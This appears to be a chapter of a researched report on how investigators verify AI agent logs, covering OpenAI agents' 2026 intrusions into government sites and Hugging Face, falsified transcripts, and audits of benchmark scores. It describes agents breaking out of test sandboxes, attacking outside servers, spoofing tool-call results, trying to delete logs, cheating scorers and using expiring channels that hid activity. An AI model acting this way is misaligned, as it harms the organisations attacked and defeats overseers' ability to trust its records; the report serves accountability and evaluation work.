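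The public services had kept their own records. One of them, urlquery, opens links in a browser to check them for malware and publishes a report with the page's title, a screenshot and the addresses the browser contacted. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* (2026) reports that Transluce, a research group that studies AI systems, had already gone through thousands of requests to urlquery and found activity from as early as 6 March. Majid and colleagues also used requests saved by the web archive Arquivo.pt and a wiki message in which an agent asked for help with an Australian health task. A wiki administrator had deleted the message, but a copy survived on another site.

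Such traces do not include OpenAI's name. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* explains that earlier investigators had connected similar traces to the company's agents by looking for identical strings of text on different sites, matching usernames, and searches for the same obscure facts, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Some traced the activity to addresses at Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The investigators found different numbers of sites, so each probably missed some. The overlap between their findings would be a poor basis for estimating the total, because many of them searched for the same strings and would have missed the same sites.

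### The records that were gone

Majid and colleagues found that the agents had reached staging environments, which are private test versions of websites, and that some of these returned data. As far as they know, all of that data was public. They also found requests for configuration files that should not be public, and an attempt to make a US Department of Education database return more rows than it should. They found no evidence that any of these attempts succeeded.

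This absence is weaker evidence if the data would have taken a route that left few records. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026) describes three such routes. The agents sent data through ntfy, a push notification service whose messages expire after 12 hours by default. From 14 June they opened private accounts on urlquery, which hid some of their browser activity from the public. They also used temporary mailboxes, and The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* adds that one was set to delete itself after 48 hours.

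Months later, the public record contains almost none of what passed through ntfy. In the formula, *c* is close to zero, so finding no sensitive data there hardly changes the probability that the agents took some. The public reports on urlquery are much better evidence, but only for the sessions they cover. The private accounts also appeared at a bad time for investigators, because activity against Australian organisations peaked between 16 and 21 June. The visible sessions may therefore not be typical of the rest. This is why Majid and colleagues could not rule out access to sensitive data, even though the data they saw was public.

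Some press reports made stronger claims about the missing records. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, the agents deleted access logs or made them inaccessible. Majid and colleagues make the weaker claim that some of the agents' tactics "left records erased or inaccessible". A message that expires on schedule is different from a log that an agent breaks into and deletes. How a record went missing also affects whether investigators can recover it. The content of an expired message may be permanently lost, but urlquery may still hold the reports from the private accounts and could release them.

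### Why the traces could not establish intent

Pippa Thompson, a co-founder of Asymmetric Security, told the Financial Times that the agents were possibly "deliberately using these tools to cover their tracks", but her company could not determine whether they were. The agents could have left the same traces if they were only trying to finish their tasks, because each tool also had an innocent use for an agent with limited web access. The Indian Express reports that the agents may have chosen ntfy because their own tools could not download the data directly. A temporary mailbox can receive the email that confirms a new account, and an account on a scanning service can unlock extra features.

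Two facts make concealment somewhat more plausible. The agents moved from public to private accounts over time, though they may have been looking for better tools. OpenAI also acknowledged in late August that its models had sometimes tried, without success, to erase or change their own activity logs during internal tests, according to The Straits Times. This shows that some of OpenAI's models have attempted to tamper with logs, but not that these agents did.

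The investigators said that the agents' chains of thought, which OpenAI holds, could help settle the matter. If an agent wrote that it was picking a private account so that nobody could read its results, that would be strong evidence of concealment. The absence of such a line would be weaker evidence against concealment, because a model may leave its reasons out of the text, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed. The formula for missing log entries also applies to missing reasons.

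### Responses and the records that could fill the gap

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was reviewing the activity of misaligned models and notifying organisations when it found a possible effect on their systems. It said most of the activity involved "routine research tasks". It also told the news agency AFP that its models often use government websites as authoritative sources. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), another of the bodies concerned, said the agents had accessed no private information. Yeni Şafak reported that the CDC, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic did not respond to requests for comment.

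OpenAI's statement is compatible with the findings of Majid and colleagues, who also saw mostly public data. It does not address the concern about the rest, which could include a few serious cases among thousands of routine ones. The SEC can know better than outsiders what its servers sent out, but its assurance is only as reliable as the logs it is based on. The findings of Majid and colleagues also need checking. Smalley wrote on 1 October that no outside experts had confirmed them. The report links to many of the archived requests, so readers can verify the requests more easily than the claim that OpenAI's agents sent them.

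Majid and colleagues call for an analysis of OpenAI's transcripts and tool calls, the internal logs of the targeted websites, and the records of the services in between. None of these would be enough alone. A website's log may show only that urlquery's browser requested a page, so anyone relying on it to identify who was behind the request would attribute it wrongly. OpenAI's transcripts can show that an agent submitted the link. If the times and addresses in the two records match, they connect the agent to the data.

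The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI is searching through roughly 50 petabytes of data and has informed more than 100 organisations. A search of this size can miss events that are in the records. If the records hold 99% of the relevant events and the search finds 70% of those, it finds 0.99 × 0.7, or about 69%, of all relevant events. A report that the search found nothing then deserves no more confidence than it would if the records held only 69% of the events and the search was perfect.

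On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI found the incident in a review of billions of past test and training runs and had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, to say it had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials", and offered supporting evidence. The agency's security staff began their own checks four days later.

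Australian officials also said that the portal contains statistics and no individual medical information, Mint reports. If that is right, the agent could not have read patients' records there, even if the logs missed some of its activity. But the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, so it might have reached other systems. Ruling that out still required records from those systems, or proof that the server could not reach them.

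OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the break-in. By then, a website that deletes its server logs after 30 days would have had no June logs left to compare with OpenAI's transcripts.

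## Checking altered and incomplete transcripts: the Hugging Face investigation of 2026

The investigators who traced OpenAI's agents across 55 websites never saw the company's transcripts. Some weeks earlier, OpenAI had let three outside researchers read about 1,300 transcripts from a different incident, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that many of the transcripts had gaps, none gave times for individual actions, and some showed commands that the agents had not run. The researchers had to find out how serious each fault was before they could rely on the transcripts.

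### The attack and the matching credentials

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a flag, which is secret text that proves the attack worked. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve this way. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, but they could all reach Artifactory, a store from which they installed software. On 8 July, some agents began using it as a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, largely about how to cheat the automatic scorer. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded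 four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the incident affected its data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in Artifactory, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and to an account on an outside storage service, where agents had been keeping files that included credentials for Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack.

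The match suggested that the two companies were investigating the same event but did not prove it, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. Hugging Face then reported that the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account had both come up in its investigation. This was much stronger evidence, because an unrelated attacker would have had to use OpenAI's server as well as the same account. Each company had held part of the evidence since the attack, but they did not compare their records until a week after it ended.

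### What each party could see

Nine days later, on 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, the last ending on 16 August.

| Party | Main records | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Transcripts, the message board, logs of its own servers, files from the storage account | Hugging Face's internal logs, except for what Hugging Face shared |
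| Hugging Face | Logs of its own servers and accounts | The agents' tasks, their reasoning and their messages on the board |
| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, a copy of the board, conversations with OpenAI's researchers | Direct access to OpenAI's servers, the research model itself, transcripts of the later attack on OpenAI's own servers |

Hugging Face was in the best position to know what had happened on its servers, but only OpenAI's transcripts could show what the agents were trying to do. Wijk and colleagues therefore relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the attack. They could check one important date against the transcripts. Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the attackers on 13 July, and the transcripts from that day show agents finding that their credentials no longer worked.

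OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, so the investigators could not question it or rerun an agent from a saved point to see whether it would make the same choice again.

The two published reports do not always agree. Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, but OpenAI counts 14. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task. The reports are also not fully independent, because the investigators worked from OpenAI's transcripts and OpenAI drew on the investigators' findings. A match with Hugging Face's records is therefore better evidence that an event took place than agreement between the two reports.

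### Tracing messages to measure completeness

OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. It had selected these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the attack, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. Such a search misses agents whose transcripts don't contain the expected words, and nobody knew how many of those agents had taken part.

The investigators could use the message board to estimate how complete the transcripts were. Some agent must have written each message, so they could pick messages at random and look for the tool calls that had posted them. If the transcripts were complete, they would find every call. The share they found is an estimate of completeness, just as one log can be used to measure the capture rate of another.

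In the first test, the investigators drew 100 messages, not counting pieces of files. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found the writers of six of the same 15. It then drew 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. The search had missed some matches, so the true figure was probably a little higher, and OpenAI estimated it at roughly 30%. In the draft report they submitted on 7 August, the investigators had already warned that they might be missing important events.

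OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a much simpler rule. The set included every ExploitGym transcript of the two models from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. About 180 of these were in the earlier set, so the total came to about 1,300.

The investigators then drew a new sample of 100 messages. An analysis agent, meaning an AI agent that they used to read the transcripts, traced 93 of them to the exact tool call. It matched six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, which leaves one message with no known writer. (The rows of the published table add up to 101. One message that came from an automatic script seems to fit two of the rows, so the investigators may have counted it twice.)

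A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. If *p* is the share traced, *n* the sample size and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true shares that are compatible with the sample:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.93 and *n* = 100, this is (0.949 ± 0.054) / 1.038, or about 86% to 97%. The table gives the ranges for the other tests, calculated with the same formula.

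| Test | Traced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, investigators' search | 3 of 15 | 20% | 7% to 45% |
| First set, OpenAI's search for the same messages | 6 of 15 | 40% | 20% to 64% |
| First set, OpenAI's larger sample | about 75 of 300 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| Final set, exact action found | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86% to 97% |
| Final set, agent found | 99 of 100 | 99% | 95% to 99.8% |

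Based on the final test, Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents in their set wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The first estimate is slightly higher than the sample alone supports, since the interval starts just below 95%. The second is reasonable, but the true share could be a few points under 90%.

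The intervals account only for chance in which messages were sampled, not for mistakes in the search. Those mistakes can be large. When OpenAI searched for the same 15 messages, it found twice as many. A message may go unmatched because its transcript is missing or because the search failed, so the share traced tends to be too low. It could also be too high, because the investigators told the analysis agent to try again with creative methods if it failed, which may lead an agent to accept a wrong match.

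The transcripts and the sample depend on the same board, which is a more serious limitation. OpenAI chose the final set of transcripts by searching for the board's address, and the investigators sampled the board's messages. An agent that communicated only in other ways would be missing from both, and the test would still give 99%. Positive dependence of this kind makes two logs look more complete than they are.

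Agents also left messages in parts of Artifactory other than the main board, and exchanged files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory. The investigators consider this estimate consistent with what they saw, but did not examine it carefully. They also scanned the transcripts for other channels and concluded that these carried a small minority of the communication. The scan could find other channels used by agents that also visited the main board, but it revealed little about agents that never did.

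### Whether the board itself was reliable

The tracing test also assumes that nobody had deleted messages from the board, because a deleted message could not appear in the sample. Agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, though they had little reason to, and the investigators never saw an attempt succeed. Wijk and colleagues think such changes are unlikely to have altered their copy in any important way.

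The investigators could not rule out that messages had been deleted, because OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the servers running Artifactory. Those rights probably made deleting messages fairly easy. The investigators had no transcripts from that attack.

Attribution was also unreliable, because any agent could post on the board under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Agents then began digitally signing important messages, and by the end of that day 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages. Signatures could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not which agent held it. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

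At first, the investigators did not know whether each name belonged to a single agent. They also thought "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was a stage of a joint project. With the larger set, they could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. They learned that each name usually belonged to one agent, and that PHASEONE was an agent that had assigned work to many others.

### Actions lost when containers reset

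Each agent ran its commands in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Occasionally a container reset, which returned both the container and the agent's memory to an earlier state. The most recent part of the transcript also disappeared, but any messages the agent had posted on the board remained.

Two of the 100 sampled messages came from a period that one agent had lost in this way. After the reset, the agent found messages it had written and noted in its chain of thought that it did not remember sending them. It could in good faith have denied sending them, and only the board would have shown that the denial was false.

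The investigators also estimated the total loss from the resets. They took the resets whose length they could judge, assumed that the others were similar, and calculated that 7.5% of the agents' running time on the board had disappeared. They think the share of lost activity was lower, about 3% to 4%. OpenAI withheld the reasons for this adjustment as intellectual property, so readers cannot check it, but the adjusted figure fits the tracing test, in which resets accounted for two of the 100 messages.

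The resets came in waves, so an average may understate the loss at the most important moments. Two of the largest waves occurred late on 10 July and early on 11 July. According to OpenAI, at 04:35 UTC on 11 July an agent uploaded the file that first made a Hugging Face server reveal internal data. The transcripts may therefore be less complete than usual for the hours when the attack began.

Some transcripts also end too early, and the investigators do not know how many. Three of the sampled messages appeared after their writer's transcript ended, one by about half an hour and another by about three and a half hours. Many agents also stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators could not establish why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Partly because of these missing endings, they could not say which forms of cheating the agents used in their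 final submissions.

### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run, but no time for any individual action. OpenAI said it could not restore the exact timestamps with the time and computing power available. The investigators could therefore put one agent's actions in order, but could not tell whether another agent had done the same thing earlier.

They started from the entries that showed the time, for example because the agent had checked the date on its computer or received a dated reply from a web server. They then spaced the entries in between evenly. If entry 200 shows 10:00 and entry 300 shows 10:20, the method puts entry 250 at 10:10. This works well if the entries take similar amounts of time. But if the first command after 10:00 runs for 15 minutes and the other 99 steps share the remaining five equally, entry 250 happened at about 10:17,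 and the estimate is more than seven minutes too early.

To test the method, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the estimate with the known time. They did this about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 90% of the estimates were within about a minute. About 280 estimates (0.2%) were off by more than five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours, but the fifth worst was off by about 20 minutes.

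These figures overstate the method's accuracy. Known times tend to cluster, so a hidden time usually has other known times close to it. The test provides little evidence about accuracy in long stretches without known times, or at the beginnings and ends of transcripts, where an estimate may be off by hours.

As an outside check, OpenAI looked up the true times of 20 actions. Ten were at moments when an agent had seen a clock, and the times given for these were correct to within seconds. The other ten fell between such moments, and their estimated times were correct to within a few minutes. The ten accurate estimates are encouraging, but they do not rule out a fairly common fault. If a quarter of all estimates were badly wrong, ten random checks would still miss every bad one about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06).

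The times in OpenAI's report allow a further comparison.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues (UTC) | OpenAI (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds Hugging Face credentials and posts them, 10 July | about 09:40 | 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server reveals internal data, 11 July | about 04:40 | 04:38 |
| An agent runs a command on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | about 16:00 | 16:07 |
| The main message board begins, 8 July | 23:00 | 16:01 |

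The first three pairs agree to within minutes. The seven-hour difference over the board is probably not a clock error. Wijk and colleagues write that the agent that founded the board discovered how to create entries there seven hours before it posted a message for others, so OpenAI may have counted one of the agent's early test entries as the first message.

Timing errors of a few minutes do not affect most of the investigators' findings, but they sometimes affect the apparent order of discoveries. At least three agents seem to have produced spoofed tool calls before the agent that made the technique popular, though the investigators note that inaccurate times could explain this. They also found an apparent case from before the board existed, but now think that the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the agent had not tampered with anything.

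### Transcripts with false commands and results

Agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the program. They altered their transcripts because they mistakenly believed that the scorer would read them and reject a calculated flag. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed. Instead, many looked for ways to make a transcript appear to show an honest solution. At least 20% of the agents in the set expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

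Some agents succeeded on a small scale. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain spoofed tool calls. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause, but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST" and came back without a pause. In another test, a command should have created a file, but no file appeared. The agents also revealed the spoofing by celebrating successful tests in their chains of thought, which they made no effort to falsify.

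A reader can therefore compare each result with its command, with the later state of the files, and with what the agent wrote about it. Even so, the investigators' earlier search for deception missed the spoofing. They discovered it on their third visit, when they followed up that search and added a separate one for tampering with transcripts. The new search also missed cases, including one by the agent that founded the board, so the true number is probably higher than the 96 it found. If it found 80% of the visible cases, for example, there would be 96 / 0.8 = 120 of them, or about 9% of the transcripts.

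All the cases the investigators found were obvious tests, such as a command made to return "SPOOFTEST". A serious attempt at deception would be much harder to notice, because the agent would show a plausible command with a plausible result, leaving no mismatch to find. Little can therefore be inferred from these cases about how many others remain hidden.

Wijk and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that extensive hidden spoofing took place. An agent had to prepare the spoofing in steps that its transcript recorded. The tests they saw were crude, and if agents had progressed from these to tampering that leaves no trace, they would have expected to find attempts of intermediate quality. They also saw no message on the board from an agent announcing such a success, although they did not search thoroughly.

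The argument about preparatory steps is the strongest of these, but such steps could fall into one of the gaps in a transcript. The lack of intermediate cases is weaker evidence, because the investigators looked for them with the same kind of search that had missed several obvious cases. Hidden spoofing is still unlikely to change the main account of the attack, since the board and Hugging Face's own records support much of it. The risk is greater for a claim that rests on a single transcript.

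OpenAI's report seems to contradict the finding. OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says that no attempt it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues say that the spoofing changed outputs in the transcripts they received, and they expect that a scoring model would have read the same kind of transcripts. But the passage in OpenAI's report is about training, so the two statements may refer to different runs.

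They may also mean different things by "affecting" a log. A spoofed result is already false when the software records it, so a transcript can be exactly as the software wrote it and still be wrong about what the agent did. Keeping the transcript where no agent can reach it would prevent later changes, but would not correct a false result recorded in the normal way.

Agents also wanted to change existing entries, especially if they had looked at the calculated flag and feared that the scorer would notice. Many edited or deleted log files in their own containers, but this did not affect the investigators' transcripts, which a separate mechanism had recorded. Some agents tried to cause a container reset because it would erase the recent part of the real transcript. The investigators found no successful attempt before 13 July, but a successful one might have erased its own evidence. Their confidence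 that none had succeeded by then comes mainly from the board, where agents reported repeated failures.

### Errors of the agents that read the transcripts

The material was too long for three people to read. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if each had been only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to read all 1,300. The investigators gave most of the reading to analysis agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

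The analysis agents made mistakes that took some time to discover. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators searched for agents that had considered warning a human, they got ten hits, of which only three to six were real. The analysis agents also wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings, so the investigators could check only part of their work.

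Other errors were less random. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and called the change a temporary diagnostic test. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the summary may have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

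GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack and cooperated with other agents in work it knew was unwanted. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but are not confident they would have noticed if it had. A reader from another company would have reduced this risk, although it might have made its own errors.

A charitable reader can distort some findings more than others. The number of messages on the board hardly depends on interpretation. But the analysis agents also reported that the agents in the transcripts very rarely thought about hiding from humans, and a charitable reader would tend to report this even if it were false. The investigators say their searches cannot rule out clearer cases of this, especially if there were only a few.

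The agents' motives are also uncertain. An analysis agent examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It concluded that about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer or obtain its code, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives overlap, since another agent's transcript could contain both a solution and clues about the scorer.

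The investigators believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. They also say they could not have investigated an incident of this size so quickly without AI. They could improve the results somewhat by changing their instructions to the analysis agents, but they expect errors remain.

### OpenAI's control over the investigation

OpenAI decided much of what the investigators could examine and publish. It set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation covered seven agreed questions, including one OpenAI had requested about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how the company had handled the incident. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The private version had contained more than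 100 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed 30, and the investigators had to paraphrase others.

OpenAI explained the dates by saying that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts and Hugging Face's account support the end date, but the investigators could not independently check whether a model had gained this access before 26 June.

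Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out in the text. They took no payment besides the computing credits. They also acknowledge a conflict that outsiders might not have noticed. They did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their main claims, and say that OpenAI answered their questions openly and supplied more data when they asked.

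The history of the data mostly supports the investigators. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of transcripts, but OpenAI preferred to keep the existing set, provided the report described its limits. After the tracing test showed how much was missing, OpenAI confirmed the result with a larger sample and supplied most of the rest. A company that wanted to hide the extent of the attack would probably not have done this. OpenAI's own report also contains unflattering facts outside the investigators' mandate. On 27 June, for example, its staff linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and advised there was no need to stop the run.

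The end date remains the most important limit on checking whether the records are intact. On 19 July, agents took control of servers that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board the next day. The investigation therefore did not cover the period when agents had the best opportunity to change the evidence, and the investigators could not examine the transcripts that would show whether any did.

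## Re-reading evaluation logs: benchmark scores and Anthropic's review of past tests

The Hugging Face investigators knew that something had gone wrong before they opened a transcript, but most transcripts come from routine tests in which nobody suspects a problem. A developer or outside evaluator runs a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an automatic scorer, and publishes the share of tasks the model passed. This score summarises the logs, and few people check it against them. Several groups did so in 2025 and 2026 and found that some scores were too high and others too low. Anthropic also found that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests.

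### Three scores from the same transcripts

METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol: about 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. All three came from the same transcripts and differ only in how METR counted the runs in which Sol had cheated.

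METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. The table shows how each rule scores these ten runs and how the same rule affected Sol's result.

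| Runs with cheating count as | Invented example | METR's estimate for Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 4 of 10 (40%) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | 4 of 7 (57%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | 7 of 10 (70%) | over 270 hours | none given |

In the example, the first rule puts the model below 50% on 16-hour tasks, so its time horizon is shorter than 16 hours. The other two rules put it above 50%, so its horizon is longer. METR fits a curve to the results for tasks of all lengths and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% at some greater length, where METR has no results to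 determine the exact point.

Each rule also depends on an assumption that the transcripts cannot confirm, because they do not show what Sol would have done if the shortcut had been closed. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats an exploit as equal to a solution. Discarding the runs assumes that they were otherwise like the rest. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval.

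Even the lowest figure could be too low, because Sol might have honestly solved some of the tasks on which METR caught it cheating. The figure could also be too high, because any cheating METR missed counts as a success under every rule. Missed cheating is a real concern because METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, relying instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

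### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found in its logs

METR checked for cheating before it published. Many benchmark scores appear without such a check, and a team led by researchers at Princeton University tested what this can hide. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They published the logs of all 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000.

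They then used a tool called Docent to search 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks, about a tenth of the total. Docent has a language model, here GPT-5, read each transcript and decide whether it meets a written criterion. The criteria covered shortcuts, ignored instructions, misused tools, obstacles in the test environment, and whether agents checked their work and corrected their mistakes.

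Some scores were too high. AssistantBench tests agents on web research tasks, and in eight cases an agent found the official answer online, either in the benchmark's own dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research by running its code, but some agents guessed the results or wrote invented values into the code.

Other scores understated what the agents could do. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent met at least one obstacle that was not its fault, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. AssistantBench also included an instruction not to guess, and some models then withheld correct answers they were not sure of. Kapoor and colleagues could not say how many of these tasks the agents would otherwise have passed. To find out, they would have had to restore each run to the point of failure,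 remove the obstacle and continue, which they could not afford.

A pass-or-fail score also treats all failures alike. In τ-Bench Airline, which simulates airline customer service, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. It scored zero, the same as an agent that gave up.

The most serious error was in the test itself. One of the agents for τ-Bench came from the benchmark's official repository, along with a file of worked examples for the model. The researchers found, by searching the logs, that this file contained tasks from the test, so the models had seen some of the answers. They had already spent about $1,000 on the runs, and they excluded every result from this agent.

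People checked at least 30 flagged runs for each of three criteria and agreed with Docent on 87%, 94% and 100% of them, so Docent raised few false alarms on those criteria. The researchers did not check any unflagged runs, so the checks don't measure how much Docent missed, and the eight cases of answers found online are a minimum.

They also show why a flag should not lead directly to a lower score. In two of the researchers' three examples, the agent found the answer and did not use it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) deals with such cases by separating three conditions: the agent was exposed to the answer, it used the answer in the run, and this affected the score. An agent that saw the answer and then solved the task independently meets only the first condition.

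### Corrections to published scores

Several of the same researchers returned to τ-Bench Airline in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those where better agents did worse. They gave language models the full log and the official answer, but not the score, and asked whether the agent should have passed. Then they checked each task by hand.

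The researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had official answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the scoring. The benchmark reports how often an agent would succeed in all five attempts at a task, so an agent that succeeds at each task 90% of the time would score only about 59% (0.9⁵). When the researchers excluded the faulty tasks, the average score for 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

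The average rose from 20.8% to 40.0% mainly because removing the 25 faulty tasks halved the number of tasks by which the total is divided. An average of 20.8% on 50 tasks is equivalent to 10.4 passes, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is equivalent to 10, so the faulty tasks had contributed only about 0.4 passes. This is consistent with their being nearly impossible to pass. But the researchers were looking for tasks that agents had wrongly failed, which made tasks that agents could wrongly pass harder to find, so 40.0% may be somewhat too high. The evidence that the removed tasks were faulty is stronger, because another group had already reported many of the faults.

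Corrections can also lower a score. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on command-line tasks, and its leaderboard accepts results from outside developers. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues examined 364 transcripts from the leading entry, ForgeCode, which had a pass rate of 81.8%. Their program, Meerkat, groups similar transcripts and has an agent compare them, so it can find patterns that don't show up in any single transcript. It found that ForgeCode was giving the model an instruction file that, on two tasks, clearly contained the exact answers. The researchers replaced the results of all runs that referred to this file with those of the next-best entry using the same model. ForgeCode's score fell to 71.7%, which would have put it in 14th place.

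Terminal-Bench's organisers judged ForgeCode less harshly than Stein and colleagues, who call its conduct cheating by the developer. The organisers say ForgeCode's agent had downloaded solutions from the internet into the file, and they changed the scores of those runs to zero. Under their rules, they remove an entry only if the developer cheated, and rescore runs in which the agent itself found a loophole. They removed two other entries, one because the developer had hidden encrypted solutions in the agent and one because the developer had uploaded the tests with it. The answers in the file justify correcting ForgeCode's score whether the developer cheated or the agent found a loophole. Which one occurred depends on whether the developer had designed the agent to fetch solutions.

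Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every passed run and has an AI judge read all of them. Developers can challenge the judge's findings. This should catch many undeserved passes, but the judge does not read failed runs, so it would not have found the faults in τ-Bench.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 past runs

Logs can also contain evidence of real damage. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its own past cybersecurity tests for similar cases (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet, looking for evidence that Claude had done so from environments that should have been sealed off. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day and had identified three incidents,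 the earliest from April, by the end of the second.

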